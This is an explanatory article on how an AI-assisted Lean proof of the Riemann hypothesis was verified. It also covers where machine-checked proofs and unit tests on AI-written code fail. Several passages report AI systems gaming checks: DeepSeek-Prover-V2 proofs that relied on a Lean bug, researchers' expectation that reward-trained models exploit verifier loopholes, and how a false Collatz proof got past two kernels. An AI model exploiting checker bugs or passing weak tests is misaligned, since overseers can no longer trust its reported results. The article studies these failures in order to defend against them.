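Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, started checking on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) compiled without errors. The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so none of their proofs relies on a `sorry`. The compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library's definition of the zeta function.

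Two tools, Comparator and a separate program built into a checker called con-leche, then compared the theorems with a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Both confirmed that the theorems were the intended ones.

Sutherland also exported the whole proof to a single file of 62 gigabytes. An exported proof is only data, so even if the original code was malicious, it could not interfere with a checker that reads the export. Several kernels accepted the proof:

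| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run on each module | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | A separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | A separate kernel written in Lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | A kernel with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
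| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted the export |

The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one construction in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the same file.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered all four of Buzzard's questions in its favour (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Sutherland had run the checks with Claude Code, a coding tool based on the same family of models that helped write the proof, but a mistake by the AI in running one check would be unlikely to produce the same export on dozens of other machines.

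### How the unfinished checks ended

According to Maier, some checks were still running on the morning of 22 November. These were the kernel stages of the main Comparator run and two runs on the full export, one with Lean's official kernel and one with a "paranoid" version that has extra protection against memory errors. This conflicts slightly with the account from the Lean and Mathlib communities, who had already listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. Either way, the official kernel had accepted every module separately.

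A shorter proof soon made these runs less important. Volunteers had tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. According to the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), this could remove only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. It compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, while the original took about 21 hours on a powerful cloud server.

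The shorter proof passed the full Comparator run. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 26 November all six kernels, including the default and paranoid ones, accepted it after five hours. The computers at the University of Waterloo did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

This check was of a different proof from the original, and the new proof uses a later edition of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland notes that some lower-level definitions changed between the two editions and that Sutherland has not formally checked that the old and new definitions are equivalent. But anyone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on the new, shorter proof and ignore the original.

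### Checkers with their own proofs

Checking a proof with several kernels protects against a bug in one of them, but separately written programs can share faults, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. The kernels could also all correctly implement the same flawed logic. A more direct safeguard is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem.

This became urgent in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, had never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In July he began working with Claude on a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. That design could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be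 practical.

A single proof, completed in advance, covers con-leche's whole method, so the checker doesn't need to justify each step as it runs. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Each statement can be translated into one about sets, and the translations of all accepted theorems are true. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of "0 = 1", even if the proof's author is trying to get a false statement accepted.

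This guarantee has assumptions of its own:

- The set theory behind the proof must be consistent. Hales explains that translating a logic like Lean's into set theory takes the usual axioms plus some extremely large infinite sets. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- Lean's official kernel must have been right to accept con-leche's proof. A bug in that kernel matters here only if con-leche's proof happens to depend on it.
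- The compiler and the runtime (the supporting software that a compiled program needs) must work correctly, because the proof is about con-leche's code and computers run the compiled version.

Con-ron reduces the last risk. Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's method. The Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a compiler bug is unlikely to explain why both checkers accept a proof. Both still depend on the assumption about set theory, and con-ron also depends on one about Aeneas.

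Claude helped write the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, one of its checkers. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof just as it would check anyone else's, which matters because Claude might otherwise seem to be checking its own work. A person still has to confirm that con-leche's theorem describes the right property, which is Buzzard's first question again.

### The work left for people

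Much of the human work came before the release. The number theorists who defined the zeta function in Mathlib had dealt with the problem at $s = 1$ well before this proof. Lean had included con-leche and con-ron for only about a month. Without this preparation, the community could hardly have answered Buzzard's questions in a day.

The work of explaining the proof had hardly begun, but its main steps are visible in outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map, divides the argument into 14 components. The central one is an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes. A zero with real part greater than ½ would affect the sum in a way the limit rules out, so no such zeros exist. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros with real part less than ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on.

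Almost all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. In the note, Alpöge credits the decisive idea to Claude and admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a guide for human readers, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. The guide reduces the proof of the upper limit to 13 simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the Riemann proof as the least understood of three AI-assisted results announced at the same time. The other two, on the equations of fluid flow, come with readable papers. Tao expects the Riemann proof to take some time to understand, though mathematicians can at least ask a human author for help. Other AI proofs have already gone through this process. In October, Quanta Magazine's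 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

The most critical view comes from two philosophers, De Toffoli and Duede, who argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. Someone who follows an ordinary proof can see why the theorem is true without trusting anyone else, but a kernel's verdict gives no such insight. Tao (2026) had raised a related concern in September that an AI solution to another famous problem, if it appeared in the wrong form, could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Many mathematicians value hard problems mainly for the methods people invent to solve them.

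These objections concern what the proof is good for and don't make it less likely to be correct. A mathematician whose paper begins "assume the Riemann hypothesis" can now drop the assumption without understanding the proof, but someone who hoped to adapt its ideas to another problem has to wait for the explanation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a similar view from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available but expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

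Readability doesn't guarantee correctness either. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours of its posting, several readers had reported problems to Vakil that AI models had helped them find.

### What one successful case can show

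The Riemann case shows that people can quickly check a proof far too long for anyone to read. But by the formula for clean test records, this single success shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 95 percent. Confidence in the proof comes from how the kernels work and from the proofs about con-leche and con-ron, so it doesn't depend on a long record of similar cases, which is an advantage over testing.

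Other large formalisations have varied in quality. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts were satisfied with Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem but found that Meta's formalisation of 26 textbooks, published in May, was full of errors.

The conditions for checking the Riemann proof were also unusually good. The proof was famous enough to attract dozens of volunteers within hours. Some had access to very large computers, and repeating the full Comparator run takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions. A less famous result may get much less attention. When Buzzard wrote his post, nobody had systematically asked the four questions about many of the OpenAI papers, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

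The greatest advantage was the short statement. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. In November, the startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement of that proof depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. A kernel can confirm that the proof fits those definitions, but a person still has to check that they describe the right groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked this carefully.

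## Where machine-checked proofs have failed or proved the wrong thing

The Riemann proof passed every check, but some other machine-checked proofs were invalid, and many proved less than people assumed. Bugs in the checker caused a few of these failures. More often, the checker correctly verified a formal statement that did not match the intended claim, or the fault was in code that the proof did not cover.

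### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI help. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the separate kernel that later accepted the Riemann proof.

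The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, so it could accept a meaningless expression there. nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, which made it accept the expression used in the disproof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, and reported the Lean bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. The nanoda bug already had a fix by then, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

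Lean's official kernel is therefore fallible. But getting past both kernels took a separate bug in each, which is a good argument for using more than one. Someone writing an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger both bugs by accident, especially since the Lean bug could only be reached by code that sends a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the front end that would normally reject it. Someone who wants to cheat can search for both bugs on purpose, so multiplying the kernels' miss rates would understate the risk that a false proof passes both.

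Separate kernels can also share a bug. The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as the official Lean kernel because its code for these definitions was a port of the official kernel's.

Some people suggested preventing authors from sending definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could instead write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions from any source.

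### Other bugs that AI models found

The Collatz bug was one of many that year. Earlier in 2026, Claude had helped find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Patrick Hulin had also found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an update fixed it three days before Kumar's disproof appeared. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

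After the Collatz disproof, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda had none of them. The online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default, and its maintainers follow nanoda's updates daily so that it doesn't fall behind again. Breitner describes the run of bugs as a short spike. A public collection of Lean checkers has since grown to 36.

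Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault in the shortcut that lets Lean trust a compiled program's answer, which is outside the kernel. A function that extracts part of a text gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. The two results contradict each other, which is enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed its usual tick marks, but the proof's list of axioms showed that it used the shortcut. The developers removed the most dangerous part of the fault within about three hours of the report and the contradiction itself within five days.

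People found all these bugs by looking for them. Breitner has seen no AI agent exploit such a bug unasked and knows only of publicity stunts made to look that way. An older case suggests how it could happen. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof-search command report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the normal way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

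That bug was in Lean's front end, and three proofs do not show that the model was looking for a loophole. But if training rewards a model whenever Lean reports success, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one, whether or not the model was looking for the bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore expect models trained this way to exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

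### Formal statements that do not match the theorem

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which allows zero, is a fairly harmless mistake. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will, because it is false. A misstatement is more dangerous if it is true but weaker than the intended theorem, because then a proof can pass.

Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, give a simple example. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$ that are at least 0,

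$$\sqrt{ab} \le \frac{a+b}{2}$$

If an AI writes "at least 1" instead of "at least 0", Lean will accept a correct proof of the changed theorem, which no longer covers a pair such as 0.5 and 0.5. A mathematician would notice this at once in a short statement, but could much more easily miss it in a definition several files away.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make a theorem vacuous. In one statement that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found, a number was supposed to be the smallest period of a sequence, so the author assumed that no smaller number was a period. Under the definition used, that assumption could never be true, so the theorem applied to no sequence and had a trivial proof. Lean's conventions cause other mismatches. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean, and so does 2 divided by 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

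Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such faults on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample. The results show that people had been scoring AI models on theorems that were false or empty, but the counts are not an error rate, because the variants share many problems and many warnings are false alarms.

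Careful experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal statements of the main results of 50 papers by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. In seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection, has 3,604 statements, and its maintainers have merged 511 corrections of misstatements.

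A successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right. The classification of finite simple groups has 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard argues in the Xena post that the strongest evidence by far for its statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the argument fails if a definition is loose enough to include groups that don't belong, because that would make the classification easier to prove.

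A project can also prove many true theorems without proving the one it set out to prove. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten related goals on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI models work together on Lean proofs. The goals were part of an effort to show that computers can multiply very large whole numbers faster than the best known methods allow. The platform marked 87.9 percent of the individual entries as proved, along with five of the ten main goals. Only three of those five established their full claim, because the other two covered only particular fixed numbers instead of the general case. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that passed the kernel but made no progress on the target theorem.

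### OpenAI's release of 722 papers

OpenAI's mathematics release in October shows how hard it can be to tell which results a Lean check covers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release covered 372 problems and that the company withdrew the three papers affected by a sign error a day later. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The release came with a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

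The lack of Lean code in all three is very weak evidence that such code works. About 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among them. The better reason to trust the other 45 percent is that Lean's kernel would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign in it.

That reason applies only to what the Lean code states. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who sees a "Lean" label next to the title could easily assume that the code proves the main result. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI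 published while some formalisations were unfinished.

### Using AI to compare statements

There are too few experts to read thousands of formal statements, so researchers have tried to automate comparing them with the results they are meant to express. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool, LeanTrail, that picks out the few Lean theorems most likely to correspond to each result in a paper and asks a language model whether any of them matches. Mickus and Petkevičius report that 17.9 percent of the results Gemini 3.8 Flash called formalised had only a weakened version in Lean. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes, but it recognised only 52.4 percent of the results that were formalised. An organisation that used GPT-6 Sol would therefore have to send nearly half of the formalised results to a person for review.

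Such a filter is needed because a formal statement can compile without matching the original problem. In *Magenta* (2026), a model wrote many formal versions of 30 competition problems. About two thirds of them compiled, and an AI judge rejected 67 percent of those for not matching the problem. The judge may have rejected some correct statements, so the true share of mismatches is uncertain.

*claimcheck* (2026) improves on a single judge by translating the formal statement back into English. One model describes the formal statement without access to the original request, and another compares that description with the request. This raised accuracy, averaged over the different kinds of case, by 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points. Giving the first model the request lowered this average by up to 3 points. People who already know what a statement should say may read that meaning into it, and models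 seem to do the same.

### When the written proof differs from the formal one

Even if the formal statement is exactly right, the written proof that came with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean check may therefore give no confidence in the written argument. When an AI translates a proof into Lean, it typically writes a draft, sees what Lean rejects, and revises until Lean accepts. The final version doesn't have to follow the original, and if the original contains an error, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

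They demonstrate this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it found the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have thought Lean had confirmed the wrong argument.

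Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. One step in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function $N^{-1}F$ using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The corresponding theorem in Lean needs $m+5$:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

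The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative. In another step, about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's and uses a different method. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not confirm these two steps in the paper, not that either step is wrong.

None of this casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and Lean checked the main result using the weaker, five-derivative bound. An error in the written proof would make no difference to someone who only wants to use the theorem. It would matter to a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere, because Lean hasn't checked that bound, and to anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true.

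Their more theoretical argument is less relevant in practice. They prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no program can always solve. Like the theorem that every language model errs on some question, this result is about the hardest possible cases and gives no estimate of how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper.

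Formalising a result can reveal errors in the written proof if someone records where the two versions differ. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method intended to make Lean check the author's own reasoning. The method divides a written proof into segments and formalises each one, so that the AI cannot replace the whole argument with a different one. So far it has been demonstrated on Euclid's geometry, where the proofs are short.

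### Bugs outside the verified code

When the output is a program, the proof usually covers only part of what runs on the computer. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved in Lean that it works. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Claude *fuzz* lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see whether it fails. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up early if it learned that the code was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105.8 million times and found no memory faults in the verified code, although such faults have affected ordinary compression software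 for decades.

They did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive headers had no proofs. It used the size stated in a header without checking it, so a tiny file whose header gave an enormous size made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, where a very large number could overflow a calculation, so that the runtime set aside too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because the proofs assume that the runtime works.

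The clean result for the verified code is also limited, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory faults and would have missed a wrong result that caused neither. The theorem about decompression doesn't guarantee much by itself either. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, so a useful specification must also define the format of the compressed data.

The post compares these results to a 2011 study of compilers by Yang and colleagues. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. The compilers they tested included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that much of its work is correct. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but found some in the front end, which had no proof. In both cases, testing was most productive on the parts the proofs did not cover.

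### Verified programs with weak specifications

The most common problem in AI-written verified code is a specification that requires too little. Many experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny function can have a *postcondition*, a statement about its result that the verifier must prove. If the pay function's only postcondition is "the result is at least 0", a version that pays everyone nothing would pass.

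A high acceptance rate can mean little if nobody checks what the verifier accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 followed a published method for writing verified programs on 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would eventually stop. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to anything in the separate specification. This measure is strict, because a good postcondition can be written out in full without referring to another file. The result also reflects the published method, whose example for the model had no postcondition either.

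Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures could come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust, but the most likely cause is a specification that didn't capture the task.

Writing the specification is hard for AI models even when writing the program is not. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 581 problems from programming competitions and asked only for a specification. It tested each specification by turning it into a program and running it on correct and incorrect solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, other leading models on 51 to 58 percent, and open models on about a quarter. Some specifications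 left out an assumption about the input, some rejected correct answers, and others accepted wrong ones. For example, a specification for finding the first place where a number occurs in a list may accept any place where it occurs. A language model used as a judge missed 26 percent of the faulty specifications that these tests caught.

Models do much better when someone else supplies the specification. DafnyBench gives them a program and its specification but removes the hints that the verifier needs to complete the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's success rate rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) then reached 92.7 percent with a system that repeatedly repairs its work using the verifier's error messages. In *A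 benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models had to write the program as well as the proof, and the results depended heavily on the language.

| What the AI had to write | Source | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing proof hints | Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | 92.7% |
| Program and proof | *A benchmark for vericoding*, September 2025 | 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, 26.8% in Lean |
| Specification | Agarwal and colleagues, May 2026 | 77.8% |
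| Specification, program and proof | Vempaty and colleagues, November 2026 | 7.8% |

The rows use different problems and models, so comparisons between them are rough, and the 2025 figures are probably out of date. The last row is closest to what most users want, since users mostly start with a description in ordinary language. The best earlier result on that set of tasks was 5.5 percent.

A specification can be tested by checking whether it rejects wrong answers. If hours beyond 40 are paid at time and a half, 45 hours at 20 dollars an hour should earn 950 dollars. A good specification would reject 1,350 dollars, while one that requires only that the result be at least 0 would accept it. The test's value depends on which wrong answers are tried. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding more varied test cases steadily lowered the models' measured success. Inputs that human competitors had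 designed to break each other's programs exposed faulty specifications that had passed the official tests.

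## How far unit tests can be trusted on AI-written code

Most programs have no formal specification, so their developers rely on tests. A *unit test* checks one small part of a program. Tests are easy to repeat, but AI-written code that passes them can still be wrong. In audits of AI-written bug fixes, about 8 to 20 percent of the fixes that passed a benchmark's tests failed more thorough ones. In another study, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed.

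### What a passing suite establishes

This version of the pay function, in the programming language Python, has one mistake:

```
def pay(hours, rate):
    if hours > 40:
        return 40 * rate + int(hours - 40) * rate * 1.5
    return hours * rate
```

At 20 dollars an hour, the code passes the earlier tests for 0, 38, 40 and 45 hours, but `int` drops fractions of an hour, so it underpays someone who worked 45.5 hours.

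Strictly, the pass shows only that the code returns the expected answers for the four tested inputs. A program that stored those answers and returned zero for everything else would pass too. People usually infer more, often with good reason. Code that is right for 45 hours is probably right for 46, because the same line handles both in the same way. The inference is weaker for 45.5 hours because `int` affects the result there, which it didn't in the tested cases.

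Researchers who study automatic program repair call a fix *plausible* if it passes the tests and *correct* if it does what the software is supposed to do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a decade of evidence that many plausible fixes are incorrect. Repair programs produced such fixes before language models existed, and so did beginner programmers, whose fixes sometimes passed the tests they had but failed others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a passing fix as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is stronger when the tests would have caught more kinds of realistic mistakes.

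### Finding the gaps in a suite

*Coverage* is the share of the code that the tests run. Measuring it reveals code that no test has run, but even high coverage is weak evidence that the results are right. In the pay function, the tests for 38 and 45 hours together run every line and still miss the mistake.

*Mutation testing* measures how well the tests catch faults. A tool inserts a small fault in the program, runs the suite and records whether any test fails. The table shows four changes to the pay function, tested with the same four inputs.

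| Change to the code | Result | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| `1.5` becomes `2` | The 45-hour test fails (1,000 dollars) | The suite detects a wrong overtime rate |
| `hours > 40` becomes `hours > 41` | All pass | The suite needs a test at 41 hours, where pay would be 820 dollars instead of 830 |
| `hours > 40` becomes `hours >= 40` | All pass | Nothing, because pay for exactly 40 hours is the same either way |
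| Removing `int` | All pass | The suite needs a test with part of an hour |

The last change corrects the program. The tool cannot detect this, but it does show that the test suite accepts two programs that behave differently. Someone then has to decide which one is right, and doing so exposes the mistake in the original. The third row shows the method's main nuisance, which is that some changes have no effect on behaviour and a person or another program has to remove them.

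In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a general rule and a tool checks it on hundreds of random inputs. This helps when the tester did not think of an input that would expose the fault. One rule for the pay function is that each extra half hour beyond 40 adds 15 dollars. The faulty version breaks this rule between 45 and 45.5 hours, where pay does not change. But it satisfies the weaker rule that working longer never reduces pay, so a tester who checked only that rule would miss the fault.

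*Fuzzing*, the method that found two bugs around lean-zip's verified code, needs no expected results because it usually looks only for crashes. A fuzzer would find that the pay function crashes when the hours field is empty, but it would miss the lost half hour because there the function returns a wrong amount without crashing.

*Differential testing* compares the program with a reference program, which supplies an expected result for any input. For the pay function, the reference could be an older payroll program. A person must still judge each disagreement, because the reference may be wrong or the input may never occur. Wu and colleagues describe 257 Java program repairs that people had labelled correct. In generated tests, 16 of the repairs behaved differently from the reference. Ten of these had been mislabelled, and the other six were false alarms.

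### Early evidence from small programs

An early demonstration that AI-written code was passing weak tests used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI. Each task had 7.7 tests on average, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generated about 80 times as many tests by using a language model and mutating inputs. The expected results came from reference solutions. The larger suite caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests, and models' scores fell.

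Most of the new tests were redundant. A version of the suite 47 times smaller was about as effective, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how well a suite detects errors.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Larger programs are harder to test. SWE-bench, the benchmark behind most of the later audits, takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should now pass, and others check that existing functions still work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

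*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches from three AI systems that passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed when fixing the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) had broken something. A company that runs its whole test suite would catch errors of this kind.

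The researchers also built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with the AI's patch and fail with the human fix, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6 percent), and the projects' own tests had caught only about a sixth of these. One such patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library that had been wrongly reporting imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let the library accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

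A patch that differs from the human fix may still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 such patches and found 22 wrong and 4 correct. The other 51 were uncertain, mostly because people had described the software problems vaguely. If the wrong patches are spread evenly, about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong. That estimate counts every uncertain patch as acceptable, so the true share could be higher.

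Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests and then reviewed the disagreements by hand. In one task, a charting library had to handle missing data in *x* and *y*. The original test removed values from both at once, so it passed a patch that failed when only *x* had gaps. On the 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the researchers found the tests inadequate, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. They also found 79 patches that had not passed the original tests but were recorded as passing because the program that reads the test log misread it.

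The largest audit rejected the most. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth. The audit also shows which testing methods contributed:

| Tests added | Average fall in score |
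|---|---|
| AI-written tests | 10.3 points |
| The same, with more tests to improve coverage | 11.3 points |
| The same, with more tests to catch planted faults | 14.6 points |

Planting faults added more than three points, compared with one point for improving coverage. This is consistent with the pay function example, where full coverage missed a mistake that mutation testing would have revealed. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

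Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be acceptable. In the paper's example, 25 patches fail because they do not handle a database password that is a number instead of text. The human fix handles this case, but the paper's summary of the task does not mention such passwords. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

No method finds every error. *Probe to Generate* (2026) planted faults in the human fixes and used the resulting tests on ten AI systems, rejecting 21 to 45 previously accepted patches from each. UTBoost's tests had rejected mostly different patches, so each set of tests missed many errors that the other caught.

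### Correct fixes that fail

Tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. The company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

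In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the description. One task description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

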